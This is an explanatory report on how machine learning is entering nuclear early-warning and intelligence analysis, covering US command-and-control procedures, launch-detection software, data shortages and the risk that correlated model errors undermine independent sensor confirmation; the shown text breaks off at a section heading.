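# How AI in early warning and intelligence analysis could change the way nuclear-armed states perceive threats

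## How nuclear-armed states detect and judge a possible attack

Nuclear early warning means detecting and assessing a possible nuclear attack before the weapons arrive. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

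The US system is the best documented. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, which the armed services built up piecemeal over decades. Under the system's governing requirement, known as "always/never", a president's launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever detonate by accident or without that order. Early warning affects both parts of this requirement, because a late warning can leave a president with fewer weapons to launch and a wrong one can prompt a mistaken launch order.

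### One warning, from satellite to president

When a ballistic missile lifts off in Eurasia, its engines burn for the first few minutes and give off intense heat. A constellation of US satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, detects that heat almost at once. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), ground stations then process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

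A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, divides early warning into three tasks (reproduced in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes 2026). Detection means picking out a launch against solar glare, aurora and known satellites. Discrimination means judging whether the launch threatens US interests, using features such as its location and heading. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust how many mistaken reports each task produces, but STRATCOM accepts that they can't eliminate them.

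Most launches concern only the officers on the watch floor. Hayes says that crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which runs the satellites, see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and armies in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. When a launch needs a judgement, officers confer. In the 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a "missile display conference", a call that linked the main command posts. The director then told the participants whether the launch threatened North America.

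The next step up was a "threat assessment conference". Officers convened one in March 1980 over launches from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the president's national security adviser the next day that launches from there were not unusual, but that the "fan" of one missile's track took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were real and the sensors had worked properly, but there was no attack.

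Today the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM give their commanders an initial statement of how confident they are that an attack is under way. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told the Federation of American Scientists that advisers then try to confirm what is happening, more senior officials join the consultation, and the president comes in if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.

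Meanwhile, the missile climbs above the horizon of the ground radars. Radars at five sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started, and their tracking data shows roughly where it will land. This second detection satisfies the rule of dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the official wording, which requires confirmation of an attack from "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Using different kinds of sensor helps rule out false alarms. For example, sunlight glinting off high cloud may resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

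The rule works only where both kinds of sensor cover the threat area. STRATCOM's instruction therefore grades each system's coverage of an area, from green for 75 per cent or more down to red for less than 25 per cent. The rule also does not bind the president, who might decide before any radar data arrives.

By then the president would be on an emergency conference call with military and civilian advisers, where the STRATCOM commander would probably present the strike options. The call becomes a formal "decision conference" once a launch order looks possible. Only the president may give that order. As the Congressional Research Service explains in its brief on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, although officers may question its legality. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, though the president could also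 wait for the attack to land.

### Tactical warning and strategic warning

Tactical warning is the detection of missiles already launched, and it comes from satellites, radars and watch officers. Strategic warning is evidence, mostly from intelligence, that an adversary is preparing an attack. Examples include warheads leaving a storage depot and bombers scattering to remote airfields.

In the United States, strategic warning is mainly a job for intelligence analysts. Pellerin (2012) reported in *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission* that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, treats it as a core mission. Its analysts use a process called "indications and warning" to spot foreign developments that could become threats. The Department of Defense (2013) has also linked its warning offices in a single network, partly to give leaders long-range strategic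 warning.

Officials and experts do not always follow this usage. In STRATCOM's instruction, strategic warning can arrive from minutes to days or longer before hostilities, and Hayes objects that this conflates two different ideas. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, apply the term to the radars and satellites themselves. The important distinction is between evidence of a missile in flight and evidence of preparations on the ground.

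*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how NORAD staff combine the two kinds of warning by assessing satellite and radar data against current intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the president is more likely to hear of a possible attack if intelligence supports the sensor data, and especially if the country is already in a crisis. A signal that might otherwise go no higher than a colonel could therefore reach the president during a crisis.

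### Errors, and the choice between firing and waiting

A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, warning of an attack that is not happening. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* covers the episode.

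A missed attack is a real attack that the warning system does not report. A nuclear-armed cruise missile could go unreported because it lacks the large rocket plume that infrared satellites detect. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study of China's warning system, describes the infrared signatures of cruise missiles and bombers as weak.

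Commanders choose whether to risk more false alarms or later warnings. The STRATCOM instruction prioritizes speed for short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad and accepts more false reports, since taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. For missiles aimed at the United States, it requires warning that is "unambiguous".

How much harm each error does depends on what a state plans to do when a warning comes. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. For instance, a US president who saw missiles heading for silos in the Midwest might order the missiles in those silos launched before they could be hit. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The usual example is a missile submarine, which is hard for an attacker to find and can fire after the silos are destroyed.

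A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has a reason to fire early instead of waiting, as a more confident state can, to see whether a warning is true. This reason can apply even before the opponent has launched anything. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that a government that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may see striking the opponent's nuclear forces first as its best option.

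Americans disagree about whether the United States should keep the option of prompt launch. Critics argue that it received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president without the option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, that a modern president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. Much of the defenders' case depends on a prediction about how leaders interpret evidence.

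### What it means to perceive a threat

In nuclear warning, a state perceives a threat when it judges that another state has the means to attack (capability), wants to (intention), and will do so soon (imminence). Proctor (2024) divides the literature on warning in much the same way, treating threats as a matter of capability and intent, and timing as a separate question.

Sensors help states judge what an adversary can do and, once missiles are flying, whether an attack is imminent, but no sensor measures intention. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, which may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat. People supply that context from what they already believe about the adversary.

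The standard account of how decision-makers interpret other states' actions is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information to the beliefs they already hold. He did not consider this simply irrational, because evidence about other states is nearly always ambiguous and nobody could make sense of it without some prior theory. The danger is that people fail to notice how much their theory shapes their interpretation, so they take an ambiguous event as confirmation of their view when it fits a rival view equally well.

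An officer's expectations can make a warning of nuclear attack seem more or less credible. When Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he did not believe that anyone would start a war with only five. An officer who had spent the previous month reading reports of American war preparations might have taken the same five missiles for the first of many.

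Warning intelligence also passes through people in different roles, each with their own expectations, before it reaches policymakers. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, argues that a wrong perception can enter at any of these stages. Hayes criticizes STRATCOM's demand for unambiguous information. He writes that real-world information is usually degraded, and that building procedures on the opposite assumption is "likely often misleading if not delusional".

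### How the nine states differ

Other states' systems differ from the American chain from satellite to president. Saltini and colleagues contrast the vast Cold War networks of the United States and Russia with China's simpler, newer system and the centralised, regional arrangements of India and Pakistan. Indian and Pakistani command hubs sit close to the political capitals, which tightens control but raises the worry that a single strike could disable it.

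| State | Warning sensors | Alert posture | Who may authorise use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infrared satellites, radars | Land-based missiles can fire within minutes of an order; first use possible | President alone |
| Russia | Infrared satellites, radars | Some land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes; first use possible | President; full procedure not public |
| China | Infrared satellites, large radars | No-first-use pledge; developing launch on warning | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping; full procedure not public |
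| United Kingdom | Fylingdales radar, US warning data | One submarine always at sea, normally at days' notice to fire | Prime minister |
| France | Radars, allies' warning data | At least one submarine at sea; first use possible | President |
| India | Radars; no warning satellites publicly known | No-first-use pledge; alert level not public | Political Council, under the prime minister |
| Pakistan | Radars; no warning satellites publicly known | First use possible; alert level not public | National Command Authority, under the prime minister (as of July 2025) |
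| Israel | Missile-defence radars, US warning data | Not public; Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons | Not public |
| North Korea | Radars; no warning satellites publicly known | First use possible under a 2022 law; alert level not public | Kim Jong Un, under the same law |

The entries for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are the least certain because those governments publish little about their warning systems. A state without infrared satellites cannot use them to check a radar warning. China now has both infrared satellites and radars, and the US Defense Department believes it intends to use them to launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads detonate. It is not publicly known whether China requires both to detect an attack before it launches. Richter and Tom think it probably does not, because Chinese military researchers write mostly about speed and technical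 fixes, but they acknowledge that published research is weak evidence of secret procedures.

### Where AI can enter

Early-warning systems already automate part of their work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) describes the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far it has gone. The details are classified, so Saltini and colleagues infer the likely uses largely from official statements and hints.

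AI can enter the chain at four points. The first is detection, where software can help decide whether a plume or a radar return is a missile. Agahi cites work by the defence company Northrop Grumman on machine learning to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The second is sensor fusion, where software can combine readings from several sensors into one track, classification or assessment. The third is intelligence analysis, where software can search for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack. In September 2026 the Pentagon sought tools for both sensor fusion and intelligence analysis through the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for software that would merge radar feeds, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores.

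The fourth point is advice to decision-makers. A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. When he led STRATCOM, General Anthony Cotton said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop".

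## How machine learning finds and classifies missile launches

A warning satellite continuously transmits infrared brightness readings for each patch of the Earth in its field of view. Nearly all record sunlit cloud, warm ground, fires or electrical noise in the detector. Software reduces these readings to a short list of moving objects, and operators judge which are missiles.

Engineers wrote the older software as explicit rules and physical equations. In machine learning, they instead supply thousands of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings until its answers match the labels. The algorithms in US warning systems are secret, but the open engineering literature describes the usual steps for detecting and classifying launches. Machine learning can replace or assist the older methods in almost every step.

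### From raw readings to a track

Launch-detection satellites commonly measure infrared light at wavelengths near 2.7 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust radiate strongly there, while the same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb much of the sunlight reflected from the ground. A plume therefore stands out once the missile has climbed above the thickest air. A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. An echo that returns after *t* seconds comes from an object *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, and a shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Agahi mentions that AI could be used even on these raw readings, to find unusual patterns that indicate a faulty sensor.

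The software then removes the background. The older method estimates how bright each patch should be, often by averaging its brightness over recent frames, and subtracts the estimate. This works well over calm ocean but badly along the edge of a moving cloud bank, where a patch can brighten sharply within seconds. A neural network, which is a program built from layers of simple adjustable calculations, can learn from past recordings how cloud edges and sun glint usually change. If it predicts the background more accurately than the older method, fainter plumes remain visible after the subtraction. Radar engineers have a similar problem with unwanted echoes, called clutter. Their older remedy discards echoes from objects that are barely moving towards or away from the radar, which removes hills and buildings but leaves birds, aurora and satellites.

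Some noise always remains, so the software needs a threshold. A classical detector reports a detection when (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* exceeds a fixed number *k*, where *x* is a reading, *μ* is the expected background and *σ* is the usual size of its random variation. In a frame of one million readings whose noise follows a bell curve, *k* = 4 produces about 30 detections by chance, and *k* = 5 produces fewer than one. A learned detector replaces this ratio with a score that also depends on the surrounding patches and the previous few seconds. It can therefore detect a faint signal that grows the way a plume does and reject a brighter flash that has the wrong shape.

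One detection could be almost anything, but several that line up suggest a moving object. A classical tracker links detections by estimating the object's position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, then predicting its position after a short interval Δ*t* as *x* + *v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*². It accepts only new detections that fall within a margin around that prediction. The method suits a ballistic missile whose engines have stopped, because gravity then largely determines its path.

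It suits a manoeuvring weapon much less well. Russia and China are developing hypersonic weapons, some of which glide and turn. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, a Space Force programme manager, told Sodders for *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article for the US Space Force, that such a weapon can disappear after its boost phase and then reappear. A tracker that has learned from recorded flights which turns are likely could connect the detections on either side of the gap. Without that connection, the second set of detections may look like a new object with no known launch point.

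### Deciding what the track is

The last step is to classify the track. Rules based on physics can tell most of the candidates apart. An intercontinental missile accelerates for roughly three to five minutes, dims briefly as its stages separate, and reaches about seven kilometres a second. A jet with its afterburner lit is dimmer and flies level. Re-entering debris is hot and fast, but falling and slowing down. Fires and volcanoes also trigger the sensors, but they stay where they are. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States retired in September 2026 after more than 50 years, also detected forest fires and eruptions.

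Space launches are harder to distinguish from missile launches, since some satellite launchers are converted missiles and the two can look almost identical for the first few minutes. To tell them apart, warning staff rely on the launch site, the heading and any advance notice.

Radar software can calculate an orbit from an object's track. If the orbit passes through the Earth's surface, the object is a missile or debris about to fall; otherwise it is a satellite. Changes in the strength of the object's echo give clues to its shape and how it is tumbling. The U.S. Space Force describes one of its newer radars, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, as designed to tell lethal objects from harmless ones in a crowded scene.

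A learned classifier combines the same kinds of measurement into a score. In the simplest version, the program multiplies each feature (speed, altitude, rate of brightening and so on) by a weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and converts *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Training sets the weights. Larger networks can also learn combinations of features that no engineer would have thought to write a rule for, and developers can update these networks by adding training examples.

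The drawback of a large network is that nobody can read the reasons for its output as they could with a rule. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, notes that an image classifier may identify a cat from scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. He fears that warning software could make equally strange mistakes, and recalls that researchers got image classifiers to mistake school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle. Those researchers altered the images on purpose, however, and an attacker has far less freedom to alter a missile's speed and altitude than the pixels of a photograph. The examples are a good reason to test warning software for odd errors, but they provide little evidence of how often such errors would occur.

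### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The best-documented learned classifier in missile warning is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). It was needed because Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Most of these are false tracks on an operator's screen, far short of a warning of attack. These figures imply only five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes reports six to 20 missiles a shift from Buckley, so the two accounts presumably count different things.

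The software analyses tracks that the existing system has formed. It assesses dozens of features in real time, including motion, speed and altitude, to separate likely missiles from the rest. The developers built it using archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's undated web page *Ground Systems* puts the reduction at 70 per cent. Even with an 80 per cent reduction, operators would face about 240 false tracks for each real one.

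The perfect record on real events is more reassuring if the study included many of them, but Sodders gives only the total number of tracks. If real and false tracks appeared in the same ratio as in daily operations, about 83 were real. With no misses in 83 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The result would be stronger if the test included extra real cases, which developers often add.

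Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software judges false. John Stengel, who directs the Northrop Grumman unit responsible, said that the system would mark a doubtful object but still show it to the operator (quoted in C4ISRNET's *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024)). Sodders describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see. If the software judged a real missile false, the operator might pay it too little attention under Stengel's account, and might never see it under Sodders's.

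The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, on a budget of $5.4 million. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that SBIRS ground stations would start using it that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that they did, so the software is best regarded as a prototype of unknown current status.

### What the training data lacks

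Developers of warning software have many launches to learn from, including tests, space launches and missiles fired in recent wars. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the SBIRS satellites, says that they detected hundreds of missiles fired at Israel in 2024. False tracks are even more plentiful. With 1,200 false tracks for every real one, a program that labelled everything false would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every real missile. Developers usually compensate by penalising errors on real missiles more heavily during training. Training also depends on the labels in the archive, which may repeat old mistakes. If an operator dismissed a real launch as glint, the program learns from it as an example of glint.

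No archive has data from a nuclear missile attack that a system could train on. Tamburrini expects the scarcity of data on nuclear launches to make trained systems less accurate, and Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that AI trained without real data from nuclear conflict could fail in an actual one.

A test flight is a nearly perfect training example for the same missile in war, because an infrared satellite detects the plume and cannot tell whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead or a dummy. But there are no comparable recordings of a large attack, in which perhaps hundreds of long-range missiles would rise together from silo fields and submarines while jamming or nuclear explosions in space degraded the sensors. Tests also tend to start from a few known ranges, usually one missile at a time. A program trained mainly on tests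 might therefore treat a familiar launch site as a sign that a track is real, and give a lower score to a launch from an operational silo.

This problem is called distribution shift. The data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, which makes its accuracy unpredictable. Suppose that a state deploys an intercontinental missile whose engines burn out after 80 seconds instead of the usual three minutes or more. Weapons designers have discussed such "fast-burn" boosters since the 1980s as a way to get past missile defences. In the training archive, every long-range missile burned for much longer, and the tracks that ended after 80 seconds were short-range rockets or false detections. The classifier has in effect learned that a short burn is evidence against an intercontinental missile, so it may give the new one a low score. The operator may not be able to tell from that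 score that the case is unfamiliar, because an ordinary classifier has to assign every track to one of its existing categories.

A rule that required three minutes of burning would also miss the new missile, but an engineer who heard about the missile could find and change that rule the same day. Whatever its burn time, the missile must reach about seven kilometres a second to cross an ocean, so a separate check on speed and predicted impact point would catch it even if nobody had seen the type before. This is a strong argument for running learned classifiers alongside the older calculations rather than in place of them.

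Northrop Grumman uses retraining to account for new and modified weapons. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the company has to add these weapons to its training scenarios as countries develop them. It can add a weapon only after someone has recorded it in flight or estimated its behaviour well enough to simulate it.

Simulation can supply some of the missing data. From a missile's propellant, thrust and flight path, software can calculate how an 80-second burn would look from any angle and through many kinds of cloud, and produce thousands of variants for training. It can also generate a salvo of 300 missiles to test whether the tracker confuses one with another. But if the designers guess the wrong propellant, the simulated plume will also be wrong, and a model can learn a simulator's simplifications, such as noise that is cleaner than a real detector's. Tests on simulated attacks have the same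 weakness, because they measure how well the model agrees with the simulator. Developers can check the simulator against test flights and wartime launches, but the check becomes less reliable the more an imagined attack differs from those launches. Tamburrini adds that even if developers could collect or simulate enough data, a classifier with good measured accuracy would still sometimes be wrong, because its decisions are statistical.

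### What is in service and what is planned

The most likely case of machine-learning software in operational use is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a new US ground system for processing data from warning satellites. Space Operations Command reported that the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's second delivery, which included new data-processing software, on 23 September 2025. The software's developer, SciTec (2025), says the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and can detect stealthier threats sooner and track them longer.

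In their announcements, the Space Force's Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command, which manages the programme, both credit FORGE with faster and more accurate processing, but neither mentions AI. SciTec has a commercial interest in the AI label and does not identify which steps use machine learning. Some machine learning is probably in service, but outsiders cannot tell how much it influences a warning.

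FORGE has also not yet taken over the job of warning of an attack on the United States. Its first users at Buckley handle theatre-level events, meaning missiles fired within a region. Sodders reported in 2025 that by early 2027 it would also support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron in what she calls its round-the-clock "no-fail mission". According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), the part that controls the satellites is due in 2028, when FORGE will fully replace the older ground system for "strategic missile warning", which despite its name is a form of tactical warning. The schedule has slipped before. In a sponsored interview with Breaking Defense, SciTec's president, David Simenc, had expected strategic operations to begin in 2026.

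The sensors are changing at the same time. SciTec added further infrared data from high-orbit satellites in October 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*), and the Space Force plans large constellations in lower orbits. Each new sensor has its own noise, resolution and viewing angle, so a model trained on SBIRS recordings can suffer distribution shift even if adversaries do nothing new. Stengel also expects more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks. FORGE's developers can at least update its software continuously, whereas the last major upgrade took 15 years, according to Simenc. But a model needs to be tested again after every update that retrains it.

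There is less evidence of machine learning in the radars. A 2020 contract summary listed by Inknowvation, a database of US small-business research awards, describes prototype algorithms for reducing the effect of harmless objects on missile-defence radars. The contractor had tested them only on a stand-in problem and planned to use measured data and better simulations next. In August 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026), SciTec's parent company, announced a $93.7 million contract to develop a common design for digitising ground-based radars. The contract is for modernisation, but digital radars would make it easier to add processing based on machine learning. The multi-sensor software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 is still only a plan.

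Evidence about other nuclear-armed states is weaker. Tamburrini quotes a Chinese government plan to embed AI quickly in national defence and President Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. These general ambitions do not show that China or Russia uses machine learning in a warning sensor. Chinese researchers have published work on combining sensors, but secrecy makes it unclear what either country has fielded. Two other nuclear-armed states, Britain and Israel, receive US warning data, so a software mistake in the American system could affect what their officers see.

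In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, recommended using AI to assist with early warning, early launch detection and combining sensor data. A footnote that Tamburrini quotes gives the purpose as "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections". Eliminating false detections was an ambitious goal, since Northrop Grumman's software left a fifth of false tracks in place in its own trial. The Commission also insisted that people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

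Five years later, in June 2026, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, although some projects continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. This is compatible with FORGE's progress, because the Space Force did not need a nuclear AI programme to bring learned software into missile warning. The same infrared satellites detect short-range missiles fired at troops abroad and intercontinental missiles aimed at the United States, and the software that already processes their data for regional conflicts is due to be used for nuclear warning too.

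## How separate sensors are combined into one assessment

An infrared satellite measures the direction of a rocket plume accurately but gives little information about its distance. If a second satellite sees the same plume from another angle, the missile must be where the two lines of sight cross. For this reason, the 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses gives regional warning its top coverage rating only where two infrared satellites can see the whole area. Combining readings also reduces noise. If two sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, averaging their readings cuts the typical error by about 30 per cent.

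Different kinds of sensor can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Durrant-Whyte's lecture notes, *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion*, give an example with two types of target and a sensor that detects targets well but cannot tell the types apart. If that sensor reports a type 1 target twice, the probabilities are 49 per cent for type 1, 49 per cent for type 2 and 2 per cent for no target. If the second report comes instead from a sensor that distinguishes types well but detects poorly, the probability of type 1 rises to 69 per cent, but the probability of no target also rises, from 2 to 15 per cent.

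### Raw data, features and decisions

Software can combine sensors at three levels, which *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) calls data, feature and decision fusion. Each level hides different information from the person who reads the result.

In data fusion, software merges the raw readings before it has detected anything. Adding together two satellite images of the same area may reveal a plume too faint to find in either one. Fusion at this level loses little information but needs data of the same type, according to *An Improved Entropy-Weighted Topsis Method for Decision-Level Fusion Evaluation System*. It therefore suits two infrared images much better than an infrared image and a radar echo. Someone reading the assessment sees one detection and cannot tell whether either satellite alone would have reported anything.

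In feature fusion, software first reduces each sensor's data to a few measurements, such as the brightness of a plume or the strength of an echo, then feeds the measurements from all the sensors into one classifier. Infrared and radar data can be combined at this level. The classifier produces a single score, say 0.97, which does not show whether both sensors' data supported it or a very bright plume outweighed a doubtful echo. The score also does not show that the supposed plume lay along the edge of a cloud.

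In decision fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which sends only its answer to the fusion centre. The centre might report a launch if any sensor does, if most do, or only if all do. A reader can see which sensors reported a launch, but a yes-or-no answer makes a signal just above the threshold look the same as an unmistakable one. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that this loss of information makes detection less accurate, especially when signals are weak. Sensors can send scores instead, but this requires more communication, which matters for the battery-powered sensors in their survey but hardly for a few large warning radars.

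Dual phenomenology requires both infrared and radar sensors to detect an attack, much like decision fusion with the strictest rule. The ground station at Buckley already fuses data from several satellites into event reports, but this does not weaken the requirement, because the satellites all count as one kind of sensor. The requirement is at risk when software merges infrared and radar data before anyone has compared the two.

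### The rule for adding evidence

The standard method for combining evidence comes from Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability when new information arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(*LR*₁) + log(*LR*₂) + …

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the sensors report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each sensor's report has a likelihood ratio, *LR*, which is the probability of that report if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none.

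Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satellite and a radar would each detect 90 per cent of attacks and each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A report of an attack from either sensor then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001, or 900, whose base-10 logarithm is about 2.95. The prior odds have a logarithm of about −6. If both sensors report an attack, the logarithms add up to −6 + 2.95 + 2.95 = −0.1, which corresponds to a 45 per cent chance that the attack is real. If the satellite reports an attack but the radar reports nothing, even though it could have seen the missiles, the radar's likelihood ratio is about 0.1 and its logarithm is −1. The total then falls to about −4, and the chance of an attack to about 1 in 11,000.

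The sum is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent. Their reports should be correlated, since a real missile ought to trigger both sensors. But when there is no attack, a false alarm from the satellite must not make one from the radar any more likely. Durrant-Whyte writes that the method relies "crucially" on this assumption, and that it fails when two sources both depend on a report from a third. The second source's likelihood ratio then has to take account of what the first has already reported, so that it adds only new information.

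The simplest way to break the rule is to count one piece of evidence twice. The US warning network sends each sensor report over a fast link and also over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software at the receiving centre deletes the second copy. Identical messages are easy to recognise, but double counting is much harder to spot when one sensor has influenced another. For example, if a satellite report prompts a radar crew to accept weaker echoes from the suspected launch area, a false alarm from the satellite makes a false confirmation by the radar more likely.

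### What a shared fault does

If the two sensors in the example have independent errors, both will raise a false alarm on the same day once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about once in 2,700 years. If a fault also triggers both sensors on 1 day in 10,000, joint false alarms become about 100 times as common, roughly once in 27 years.

| Invented example | Independent errors | With the shared fault |
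|---|---|---|
| False alarms from each sensor | 1 day in 1,000 | 1.1 days in 1,000 |
| False alarms from both on the same day | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 101 days in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a warning from both is real | 45% | 0.8% |

The fault raises each sensor's false alarm rate by only a tenth, so someone who tested the sensors separately would probably miss it. It also has about a 70 per cent chance of not occurring at all in ten years of operation. Yet it greatly weakens the radar's confirmation as evidence of an attack, because one in 11 of the satellite's false alarms now comes from the shared fault, and the radar confirms every one of those. A report from the radar should therefore multiply the odds of an attack by about 10, but software that treated the sensors' false alarms as independent would still multiply them by more than 800.

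Radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, which rules out many shared faults. But the classifiers that interpret their readings can still share a fault if their training data has the same flaws.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained different kinds of model on the same data and checked whether they made errors on the same cases. Every pair of models predicting Californian house prices had positively correlated errors. In a test with photographs of common objects, networks of similar design had strongly correlated errors, while some dissimilar models had only weakly correlated ones. They also built eight house-price models that were identical except that each lacked a different input, and found moderate to strong correlations between their errors.

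These experiments probably overstate the problem for dual phenomenology, because their models received the same or nearly the same inputs, while infrared and radar classifiers receive different ones. But even a weak correlation can make false agreement much more common when both errors are rare. Li and colleagues treat a coefficient above 0.7 as strong. In the invented example, the correlation between the two sensors' false alarms is only 0.09, yet false agreement is 100 times as common as it would be with no correlation.

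Training could introduce a correlation of that size in several ways. Developers who are unsure how to label an old radar track might use the satellite crew's decision from the time. If the crew was wrong, both classifiers learn the same mistake. Developers might also use one simulator to generate infrared and radar examples of a missile that nobody has seen in flight. If the simulated flight path is wrong, both classifiers could make errors about that missile.

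Using copies of one model for several jobs is riskier still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten language-model agents on 50 forecasting questions. When all ten used the same model, they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their combined forecasts were 67.6 per cent accurate, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. The agents all answered the same questions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Still, an officer who received separate assessments of the infrared data, the radar data and the intelligence from three copies of one model would have less confirmation than it seemed.

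Models can fail together for reasons other than shared training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may both be right on easy cases and wrong on hard ones without depending on each other. For instance, a satellite launcher on an unusual heading could look like an attack to both an infrared classifier and a radar classifier, even if their developers had kept them carefully separate. The formula overstates the evidence whatever the cause, but the cause matters to an engineer who wants to fix the problem, because separate training data would help only if shared data had caused it.

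*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore recommends looking at how often models fail together, as well as at each model's own error rate. This is good advice for missile warning but difficult to follow, because a fault that appears on 1 day in 10,000 may not show up in decades of records. Developers would have to search for it with deliberately difficult tests.

### One score in place of two confirmations

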